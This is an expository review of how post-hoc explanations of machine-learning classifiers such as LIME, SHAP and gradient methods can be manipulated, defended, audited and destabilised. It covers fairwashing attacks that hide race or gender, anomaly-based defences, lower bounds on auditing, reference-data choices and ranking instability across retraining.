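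In the loan example, let income and payment record take any value between 0 and 1, so that $f=x_1x_2$ is smooth. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(1,1)$. The coefficients $(x_2,0)$ reproduce the score exactly but have a penalty of 1 at that point. Splitting the credit evenly between the two features, with $(x_2/2,\,x_1/2)$, reduces the penalty to 0.71, so training would favour this explanation.

The penalty encourages stability but does not certify it. For the "larger of two features" model, the coefficients can be $(1,0)$ when $x_1$ is larger and $(0,1)$ when $x_2$ is. They reproduce the output exactly and equal the gradient except where $x_1 = x_2$, so the penalty is zero at almost every input even though the coefficients jump across that line. If a network computes its coefficients continuously, they can't jump, but they can change steeply enough to come arbitrarily close to a jump. Training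 also reduces the penalty only on average over the training examples, which leaves other inputs unchecked.

The measured loss of accuracy was modest. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the highest setting, although this raised the number of errors per 10,000 digits from 89 to about 130. On COMPAS, the self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for a logistic regression. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described its 78.56% on CIFAR-10 as similar to other models of that size. On the COMPAS and breast cancer data, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, but a moderate penalty often improved accuracy.

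The explanations were also much more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and the other methods, according to the local Lipschitz estimate. Part of this advantage may arise because self-explaining networks report coefficients, whereas SHAP reports contributions, which vary with the input even for a linear model such as $f(x)=10x$. When the concepts are learned, the estimate also divides by the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input, so an explanation looks more stable if a slight alteration to an image changes the concepts a lot.

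Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that this weakness matters. They altered images of digits so that the concepts came to resemble those of a different digit, while the predicted label stayed the same and the coefficients hardly changed. They also tested a related network whose coefficients are the same for every input, which gives it a perfect stability score of zero, but after the alterations the learned example closest to an image often showed the wrong digit.

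Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concepts to resist such changes or requiring them to be smooth. *Q-SENN* (2023), a later version of the self-explaining network, addresses a different complaint, that the original was inaccurate and didn't work on datasets more complex than MNIST. Q-SENN works on ImageNet and uses an average of five learned features per class.

Certifying the original design would require upper limits on how fast both the coefficients and the concepts can change. The CIFAR-10 version computes its coefficients with eight layers. If each layer could at most triple the distance between two inputs, multiplying the layers' limits would give a bound of 6,561 for the coefficients alone.

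## Misleading explanations from queries on unrealistic inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a real prediction by running the classifier on artificial inputs. Many of these inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike any the classifier receives in use. The classifier's outputs on them can determine the explanation even though they never decide a real case. The owner of a classifier can therefore change its explanations without changing its decisions.

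LIME's perturbed samples are often easy to recognise as artificial. If the user turns off binning for tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so a yes-or-no feature coded 0 or 1 might become 0.37. SHAP uses real values but combines them from different people. It might combine a 19-year-old applicant's age with 30 years of work experience from someone in the reference data. Clashes like this become more common as the number of related features grows. Suppose ten features form five pairs, and the features in each pair always go together in real records. If a coin flip decides which of two very different people supplies each feature, only one mixture in 32 takes both features of every pair from the same person.

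In the earlier lending example, borrowers are either good on both income and payment record or bad on both. Three classifiers approve the good borrowers and reject the bad ones, differing only on the two combinations that never occur. The table shows how SHAP and LIME explain an approval. SHAP's reference data contain the two kinds of borrower in equal numbers, and LIME uses all four combinations with a kernel width of 1.

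| Who the classifier approves | SHAP, income | SHAP, payment record | LIME, income | LIME, payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a good income | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anyone with a good payment record | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only applicants good on both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Nobody could tell these classifiers apart by looking at the lender's decisions. Each explanation correctly describes its classifier, including how the classifier treats applicants who don't exist. A lender can therefore choose how its classifier treats those applicants purely to get a convenient explanation.

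### Classifiers that hide their use of race or gender

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) considered an owner who wants to deploy a biased classifier but has to let customers and regulators query it. The owner can apply the biased rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to records that look like LIME's or SHAP's artificial samples. Real people then get biased decisions, while the explanations mostly describe the harmless rule.

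The researchers started with discriminatory classifiers that used only race on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 American communities, and only gender on German Credit. The harmless rule used a "decoy" feature instead. This was an artificial feature unrelated to race for the first two datasets, and the size of the loan payments relative to income for German Credit.

The table shows how often race or gender was no longer the top-ranked feature in the explanations of test records, and how often the altered classifier made the same decision as the original.

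| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost first place under LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Lost first place under SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Lost first place under SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Same decision as the original, LIME attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the original, SHAP attack | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack fooled LIME easily. In one COMPAS explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy feature's went from 0 to 0.42. Changing LIME's kernel width or distance measure did not affect the attack's success, and the attack changed no decisions on the test records.

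The attack on SHAP changed some real decisions, probably because SHAP's mixtures look more like real records and the classifier sometimes mistook real records for them. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the decisions differed from those of the original rule. If the harmless decoy rule agreed with the original half the time by chance, it decided about half of all cases. An explanation that names the decoy is correct for those cases, so the 100% figure for SHAP overstates how often it was misleading.

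SHAP still ranked race first more often when the harmless rule combined two decoys rather than using one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, which fixes the total of SHAP's attributions. If no single feature explains this total, SHAP tends to spread it over several.

Suppose a classifier has ten features, and an applicant passes the biased rule but would fail the harmless one. The classifier applies the harmless rule to every mixture, and each rule approves half of the reference applicants. The attributions must add up to 0.5, which is the applicant's score of 1 minus the average score of 0.5. With one decoy, the decoy gets −0.4 and the other nine features get 0.1 each, because the score rises to 1 only when the last feature completes the real record, and each feature comes last in a tenth of all orders. With two decoys that matter only in combination, each decoy gets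 −0.15 and the other eight features still get 0.1 each.

The sensitive feature now ranks much closer to first, so a small flaw in the disguise could make it rank first. However, it gets no more credit than features that neither rule uses.

### Redundant features and gradient explanations

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a related result for several gradient-based explanations. They assume that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target explanation, they show that a second classifier exists that gives the same output everywhere on the surface but has nearly the target explanation. If the surface has $k$ dimensions and the data have $d$ features, the mean squared error between the new explanation and the target is at most

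$$\frac{k}{d},$$

after rescaling the gradients and the target to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For an image with 784 pixels and a surface of 16 dimensions, this is about 0.02. The result holds because real data determine the classifier's slope only along the surface, and most directions point away from it.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The lender then adds a feature for taxes paid, which are always 40% of income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, so the lender can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision. If it adds 1,000 times this quantity, the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible in the gradient.

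The theorem doesn't cover LIME or SHAP, but SHAP has the same problem in this example. If the reference data contain equal numbers of men and women, and a woman's income is one unit above average, SHAP attributes −0.9 of her raw score to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. An auditor who treated income and taxes as a single feature would see a contribution of only 0.1, because their attributions nearly cancel.

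Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose explanations showed the number 42, whatever was in the picture. The new classifiers gave almost the same outputs as the originals, and their accuracy differed by about 0.2 percent.

Owners can also mislead people by choosing a biased set of reference samples, which can hide a feature's influence from SHAP. Changes to the training data can also alter explanations, because they change what the classifier learns. Khan and Khan (2026) found in *The Unseen Hand* that swapping scores between people can reduce SHAP's attribution for a protected feature to almost zero.

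### Defences and their assumptions about the adversary

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, use anomaly detection to find classifiers that treat artificial inputs differently. The auditor first collects real records and asks the classifier to decide each one. For each artificial sample, the auditor then looks at the nearest real records and computes

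$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision as the sample and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those with the opposite decision. Suppose a sample is at a distance of 1 from approved applicants and 3 from rejected ones. An approval scores 0.75, while a rejection scores 0.25 and looks out of place.

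If artificial samples have much lower scores than real records, the auditor has reason to suspect an attack. The auditor can also discard the low-scoring samples, draw replacements and run LIME or SHAP again. Carmichael and Scheirer report that, on real data, this approach detected Slack and colleagues' attack and exposed the features it was hiding.

They assume that the owner sees only the queries and doesn't know which explainer the auditor uses or when the audit takes place. They don't consider an owner who knows about the test and designs the classifier to pass it. A classifier that wasn't designed to deceive might also fail the test, because training does little to determine how it behaves far from real data. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive.

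#### More realistic samples

Another defence is to make the artificial samples more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three methods that weakened Slack and colleagues' attack. Neighbourhood SHAP takes its reference data from records similar to the one being explained. EMaP changes inputs while better preserving the shape of the data. CLIME lets experts write constraints that rule out unsuitable samples, but it works only with discrete data.

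If artificial samples were indistinguishable from real records, even an owner who knew exactly how the defence worked couldn't treat them differently without also changing real decisions. But the samples have to be very good, especially to protect SHAP. Slack and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how well a classifier could tell real records from artificial ones. LIME became very vulnerable above about 0.8, while SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, though more gradually. A modest improvement in the samples might therefore protect LIME but not SHAP.

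Realistic samples also limit what an explanation can show. If the lender's classifiers are run only on borrowers who are good on both features or bad on both, no explainer can determine which feature each classifier uses.

Anders and colleagues apply a similar idea to gradients. They estimate the surface the data lie on and keep only the part of the gradient that runs along it. For the lender, this gives weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, both before and after the manipulation. The original classifier ignored taxes, but taxes still get some weight because their effect can't be separated from that of income in real data.

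Anders and colleagues also considered an owner who knows about this defence and trains a classifier to defeat it. The explanations were still considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary gradients. The main drawback is the time needed to estimate the surface, which was about 48 hours on four GPUs for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They say that estimating it for ImageNet is challenging and requires a lot of computation.

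#### Multiplying LIME and SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied each feature's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value. They hoped that the product would keep LIME's resistance to less accurate attacks but fail more gradually than LIME. They reproduced the attack on COMPAS, and in their tests the product's accuracy at explaining the classifier stayed above 0.8 until the attack's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually.

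This assumes that the owner designed the attack for LIME or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would need an attack designed for the combination.

Multiplication also makes the combined score zero whenever either factor is zero. Suppose an attack fools only LIME, which gives race 0 and the decoy 0.42, while SHAP gives race 0.4 and the decoy 0. Both products are zero, so the combined explanation hides the role of race that SHAP alone would have shown. The product can also get the direction of a feature's effect wrong, because two negative values have a positive product. SHAP values can be negative, although Chauhan and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1.

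Showing the LIME and SHAP explanations side by side would preserve any disagreement between them. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so a disagreement could be a useful warning. But the two methods also often disagree about classifiers that weren't designed to fool either one.

### What an outside auditor can establish

These defences require an auditor who can query the classifier freely. Customers and campaign groups often have only the decisions and explanations that people received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how many decisions and explanations such groups would need in order to check whether the explanations match the classifier.

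They treat an explanation of an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ around it and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate $f$ there. For example, a lender might say that it approves applicants with a good income and little debt. The region contains everyone who meets both conditions, and the simple classifier approves them all. The explanation's local loss is the share of real cases in the region for which this is wrong:

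$$L(x)=P\bigl(g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr).$$

The auditor gets $n$ random cases from the population, each with a decision and an explanation, but can't choose the cases. The auditor must then estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. Because the local loss is computed only on real cases, this audit could in principle expose Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME. A surrogate that relies on the decoy would often be wrong about real people whose decisions depend on race.

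It is hard to find enough real cases inside each region. Suppose an explanation sets conditions on 20 independent features, and half of all applicants meet each condition. Only about one applicant in a million meets all 20. If a campaign group collected 100,000 decisions, there would be only about a 10% chance that the collection included another applicant inside a given region. With three such conditions, about 12,500 of the applicants would fall inside the region.

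One extra applicant per region isn't enough either. Suppose every explanation at one lender is wrong for 20% of its region, while at another lender 40% of the explanations are wrong for half of their region and the rest are perfect. If the auditor sees one other applicant in each region, the explanations will be wrong for 20% of those applicants at both lenders. But with $\gamma=0.3$, none of the first lender's explanations is unacceptable, while 40% of the second lender's are.

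Two applicants per region would distinguish these lenders, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct harder cases that require many more. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two error tolerances that the auditor sets. The lower bound in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* shows that, for any auditing method, there are classifiers and explanations that defeat it at least a third of the time if

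$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When $\epsilon$ is small, the required number of cases grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. This is a worst-case result, so some explanations with small regions may be easier to check.

They also give an auditing method that always works with enough data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about

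$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the tolerance for the threshold $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ is the tolerance for the estimated share of bad explanations. With $\gamma=0.3$ and both tolerances at 0.1, this is about 9,000 cases for the explanation with three conditions and 1.1 billion for the one with 20.

Larger regions don't always solve this problem, because a simple classifier may not be accurate over a large region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres. The classifier puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball is either wrong at least a sixth of the time or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than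 a billionth of the data.

SHAP falls outside this framework because it doesn't specify a region or a simple classifier that applies there. SHAP explanations are therefore harder to audit, since they give no clear prediction about other applicants. Even for methods that fit the framework, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust. An explanation could match every nearby decision and still mislead in other ways.

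### Opposed interests and access to the model

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between situations where everyone wants the same thing and those where interests conflict. A developer debugging a model wants an informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the customer can't use to challenge the decision.

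Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank doesn't need a special attack, because it can choose among many plausible explanations by selecting the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the classifier itself. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations of the same prediction could be quite different. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

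They conclude that an examiner who can query the classifier should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly. This would work for Slack and colleagues' COMPAS classifier, whose biased rule labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Counting its decisions by race would reveal the bias, even if its explanations looked harmless.

Subtler bias is harder to find by counting decisions. If a lender approves more men than women, the count doesn't show whether its classifier uses gender or something related to gender, such as income. An examiner could change only the gender on each application and query the classifier again. But some of the altered applications may be unrealistic, so a classifier like Slack and colleagues' could apply its harmless rule to them.

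In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), honest explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit, although the theoretical worst cases remained discouraging. *XAudit* left auditing with incorrect explanations to future work, but that case matters most when the model's owner has something to hide.

Most people who receive a decision can't run these tests and have to rely on what the owner tells them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A non-binding recital also mentions a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the regulation created no general right to an explanation and that the Court of Justice had yet to settle what it required. Official guidance called for a simple account of the reasons, but not necessarily disclosure of the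 algorithm. This leaves the owner considerable freedom to choose a convenient explanation.

An auditor could do better with access to the model or even its training data, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest giving to a third party. An auditor who could query the model freely could create cases inside a tiny region instead of waiting for real ones, but the classifier might detect that they are artificial. Training data would provide more real cases, and the source code might reveal a component that separates real records from artificial ones.

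Bordt and colleagues agree that a code review could detect some explicit attacks. They doubt that a review could establish which of several plausible explanations is correct, or whether the owner should have chosen a different classifier.

Owners often refuse this kind of access to protect their intellectual property. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) respond to Bordt and colleagues' criticism with a system that keeps the model's weights secret. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each decision, the owner provides a zero-knowledge proof that the prediction and the LIME explanation came from those weights. The customer can verify this proof without learning the weights. The owner and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the owner can't keep rerunning LIME until it gives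 a convenient explanation.

Proving LIME's calculations is slow, so the system checks that its solution is optimal rather than solving the problem again inside the proof. For neural networks with standard LIME, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and the customer could verify it in 0.12 seconds.

ExpProof prevents an owner from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but it doesn't stop Slack and colleagues' attack. Their altered classifier is a single model, so an owner could commit to it, run LIME correctly and give the customer a valid proof of a misleading explanation.

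## The effects of reference data, correlated features and retraining

Two analysts can compute exact SHAP values for the same classifier and applicant and get different attributions, even if neither makes a mistake or wants to mislead anyone. SHAP calculates how much each feature contributes to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, so the attributions depend on the baseline the analyst chose.

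### Reference data

In the earlier loan example, switching the reference case from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the approved applicant's attributions from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to $(0,\,1)$.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that we can only ask how far a feature is responsible for an output after specifying what the input should be instead. Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who is bad on both features. If the reference data contain only approved applicants, each feature gets −0.5. If they contain only rejected applicants, each gets 0, because combining her features with those of another rejected applicant never produces a score of 1. Rejected applicants are therefore a poor reference for explaining to her why the lender turned her down.

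The mix of reference cases affects attributions even for a very simple model. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example by Sundararajan and Najmi in which the model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of the reference data and the second in 10%, then an input of $(2,2)$ gets attributions of 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the more unusual value contributes more to an unusual output. This defence is reasonable, but it means a small attribution doesn't show that the model is insensitive to a feature.

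### Marginal and conditional SHAP

When features are correlated, the analyst must also choose between the conditional rule, which takes replacement values from cases that share the known values, and the more common marginal rule, which ignores the known values. The two rules give different attributions for the lender's income-only model, and a similar example from Janzing and colleagues shows why. A classifier returns feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which is an exact copy of feature 1 in all real data. Each feature is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and the input is $(1,1)$.

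| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. If feature 2 is 1, feature 1 must also be 1, so the conditional value rises. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal attributions of $(0.5,\,0)$ and conditional attributions of $(0.25,\,0.25)$.

Janzing and colleagues favour the marginal version. They treat the classifier as a machine whose inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, an experimenter would set them by hand and leave the others to vary as usual. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, the expected output is then

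$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. They use the copied feature to show that a nonzero conditional attribution doesn't prove that the classifier uses a feature, a problem that Sundararajan and Najmi had already noticed. This seems to contradict the rule that Shapley values give nothing to a useless player. But the rule applies to the value function, and in the conditional value function feature 2 is useful.

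Janzing and colleagues therefore think Lundberg and Lee's original conditional definition is wrong and the marginal approximation to it is right. They warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

The main argument for the conditional version is that it doesn't need to run the classifier on impossible inputs such as $(1,0)$. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites work by Aas and colleagues, who argue that marginal values can give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Conditional values can also reveal a proxy. If feature 2 were race and feature 1 a postcode that perfectly predicts it, race would get a value of 0.25. This would be a useful warning about who the classifier favours, but it would wrongly imply that the classifier reads race.

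Causal knowledge can help choose between these answers. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes counting the effects that changing one feature would have on the others. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting feature 2 by hand doesn't change feature 1, and the attributions are $(0.5,\,0)$. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the attributions are $(0.25,\,0.25)$. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values instead average only over feature orders that put causes before effects. Both methods require the causal order, which SHAP users often don't know.

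Amoukou and Brunel note that researchers still debate which version to use, often framing it as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The marginal version is better suited to a lender explaining how its classifier reached a decision, even though it relies on unrealistic inputs.

Many researchers misread attributions as facts about the outside world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, for example about what drives customers to leave. In simulations where the true relationship was linear, SHAP and LIME often failed to recover the direction of a feature's effect, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

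Part of the reason, for SHAP, is that it measures a feature's contribution relative to the feature's average. Suppose a score rises by 3 for each unit of income, and an applicant's income is 0.1 below average. SHAP gives income a value of −0.3, which correctly describes this applicant's position but looks as if higher income lowers the score. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which here gives 3. This and their other corrections helped but did not remove the problem.

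### How features are encoded

An analyst may also group ages into ranges or merge small categories before explaining a prediction. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested such choices on two sets of Virginia census data, one covering the incomes of 46,144 people and the other the public health insurance of 25,524. They kept an XGBoost classifier fixed and changed only how they represented age and race.

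For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth when the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. Across their tests, the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places, although the list of features was longer because they had turned every category into its own yes-or-no feature. When age originally ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Merging the White category with either the Asian or the Black category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. An owner could choose an encoding to make a feature seem less important, but an analyst could also choose the same encoding innocently.

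Grouping ages can shrink the attribution SHAP gives to age. For example, if a score rises by 0.01 per year of age and the reference applicants are 30, 40, 40 and 50 years old, the 30-year-old's age gets an attribution of $0.01\times(30-40)=-0.1$. If everyone under 50 is then grouped and given the group's median age of 40, the reference average rises to 42.5 and the same applicant's attribution shrinks to $0.01\times(40-42.5)=-0.025$.

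However, the classifier now receives an age of 40 instead of 30, so its score also changes from 0.3 to 0.4. The new attribution is correct for the altered input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) raises this issue and measures changes in both the prediction and the explanation. It uses a fixed random forest trained on the Adult income data and groups age in two ways, each with three different numbers of groups. Feature rankings barely changed, and simply rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than grouping did.

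These results are compatible, because Hwang and colleagues report large changes in the rank of one feature, including the worst cases, while the newer study tested a different model on different data. The newer study's comparison with repeated runs is a useful control, because a change no larger than the explainer's random variation isn't evidence of an effect of the encoding.

### Disagreement between methods

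Many analysts run more than one explanation method and find that the results conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they counted as disagreement and built measures of it from their answers. Of those interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work. According to Elangovan and Ting's summary of the experiments, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients frequently gave conflicting explanations across four real datasets, and practitioners had only ad hoc rules for deciding which to believe.

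The interview figure shows that the problem is familiar, but not how often two explanations of the same prediction conflict. Explanations can also conflict without either method being wrong. Suppose a score is three times income plus savings, both in standardised units, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on income and 2 above average on savings. SHAP gives income 0.3 and savings 2, while LIME, with binning and the penalty turned off, gives income 3 and savings 1. The rankings differ because SHAP measures how much each feature moved this applicant's score from the average, while LIME here measures how much an extra unit of each feature would raise the score. An analyst who knows which of these quantities matters can choose the method that measures it, which is better than picking the more plausible-looking chart.

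### Why retrained models rank features differently

In every case so far, the classifier stayed the same. Retraining can replace it with one, like the lender's income-only model, that is just as accurate but has different explanations.

Correlated features make this likely. Gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose salary and bonus predict repayment about equally well and have a correlation of 0.9. Random sampling of the training rows may decide which of them the first tree uses. If it uses salary, it removes much of the signal that the two features share. Salary leaves only $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of bonus's variance unexplained, so later trees gain less from using bonus. With another random seed, the two features may swap roles. Random forests are less affected because they grow their trees independently,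 so the choices tend to even out.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured how much SHAP feature rankings change between training runs, using all 190 pairs of runs for each type of model. Over 47 features, the average rank correlation was 0.917 for a linear model and between 0.76 and 0.79 for tree ensembles. Much of the tree ensembles' variation came from features that hardly mattered. But the most important features also differed substantially between types of model, even though the models' accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

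In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) separated the effect of retraining from variation in the explainer. They trained one neural network on breast cancer data and explained it 20 times with KernelSHAP, using a different random set of 50 reference cases each time. Of the 435 feature pairs, 11% were unstable (the order of the two features flipped more than 10% of the time). With 200 reference cases, this fell to 4%. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% of the pairs were unstable. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between the networks, so explaining one network more precisely could not have removed it.

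Correlation alone isn't enough to produce these flips. In their XGBoost models for the same data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs, although age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86.

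### An impossibility argument

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. It concerns global importance, usually the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs, and asks for a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
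- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in some order. (This is unrelated to local accuracy, which some papers also call completeness.)

Now suppose one model attributes more to salary and another attributes more to bonus. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking must put salary first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

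This proof is valid and almost as simple as observing that one list can't match two different lists. The important question is when similarly accurate models rank features in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues prove that this happens if the features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, the training method has no built-in preference between them, and each model gives them unequal attributions. They admit that their argument for the last condition is informal. Real features are rarely exactly symmetrical, so each case needs testing.

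The preprint also uses stronger axioms to predict *how* unequal the attributions will be. One says that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Another gives formulas for the numbers of splits, which imply that the feature used first has $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many splits as its partner, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this ratio should be 5.26, but the researchers measured ratios from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction that is more accurate for trees with a single split.

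For a group of five features with a correlation of 0.9, the split formulas add up to about 1.48 splits per tree, which is impossible if each tree has only one split. The proportionality axiom is only approximate, since importance per split varied between features or models by about 35% for single-split trees and 66% for deeper ones.

Caraker and colleagues checked their 305 theorems with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the 16 axioms, but not that the axioms describe XGBoost. It also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. The short impossibility proof uses none of the axioms, so these problems don't affect it.

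#### How common is the instability?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found instability in 52 of the datasets (68%). They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20.

According to the preprint's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey didn't measure this. A dataset could count towards the 68% because of just two features near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with many features also have many more pairs of features that could qualify, which helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

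Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models can miss some instability. They put the chance of detecting it at 60% in one place and 32% in another. But testing many pairs also produces false alarms. A pair whose less common order occurs in only 5% of models in the long run still has about a 7.5% chance of appearing in that order in three or more of 20 models. With 20 independent pairs like this, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold is 79%. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 68%.

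Caraker and colleagues simulated loan decisions, which is closer to what an applicant would experience. They trained 25 models on 10,000 artificial applications with five correlated types of income, including salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which involves training many models, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reporting a tie if the difference between two features isn't statistically significant. A lender would keep using its original model for decisions and train the others only to explain those decisions. The companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), found that using a single large ensemble instead didn't remove the instability, and that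 a very large one made it worse.

On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to 3–4%, though the preprint's summary claims less than 1%. For the two measurements of tumour size, the rate was still about 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but the team had trained only 50 models, so every group of 50 drawn without repeats would be the same. This pair needs about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%, according to the team's own formula.

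A tie is incomplete, and it is also unfaithful by the preprint's first definition, which requires a ranking to put salary above bonus if salary has the larger attribution. When Caraker and colleagues say that DASH has no unfaithfulness within a group of symmetrical features, they count only rankings that assert the wrong order as unfaithful.

This matters most for individual decisions. Suppose half of a lender's possible models use only income and the other half use only the payment record. The lender deploys one that uses only the payment record, and it rejects someone with a good income and a bad record. Averaged over all the models, the two features would be tied, but income played no part in this decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend using that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability. The same advice seems right for explaining a decision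 to a rejected applicant, although Caraker and colleagues suggest that lenders report tied features as a group in their legally required notices.

They also claim that using SHAP to check a model for proxy discrimination is like tossing a coin, because two training runs can produce opposite findings. But if one model relies on postcode and another on income, an auditor who flags the first and clears the second may be right both times, because the models differ. The randomness comes from training, which determines the model that applicants face. Averaging explanations across models is more useful to someone who wants to know what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, and Ragodos and colleagues also found that averaging over accurate models brought explanations closer to the true effects.

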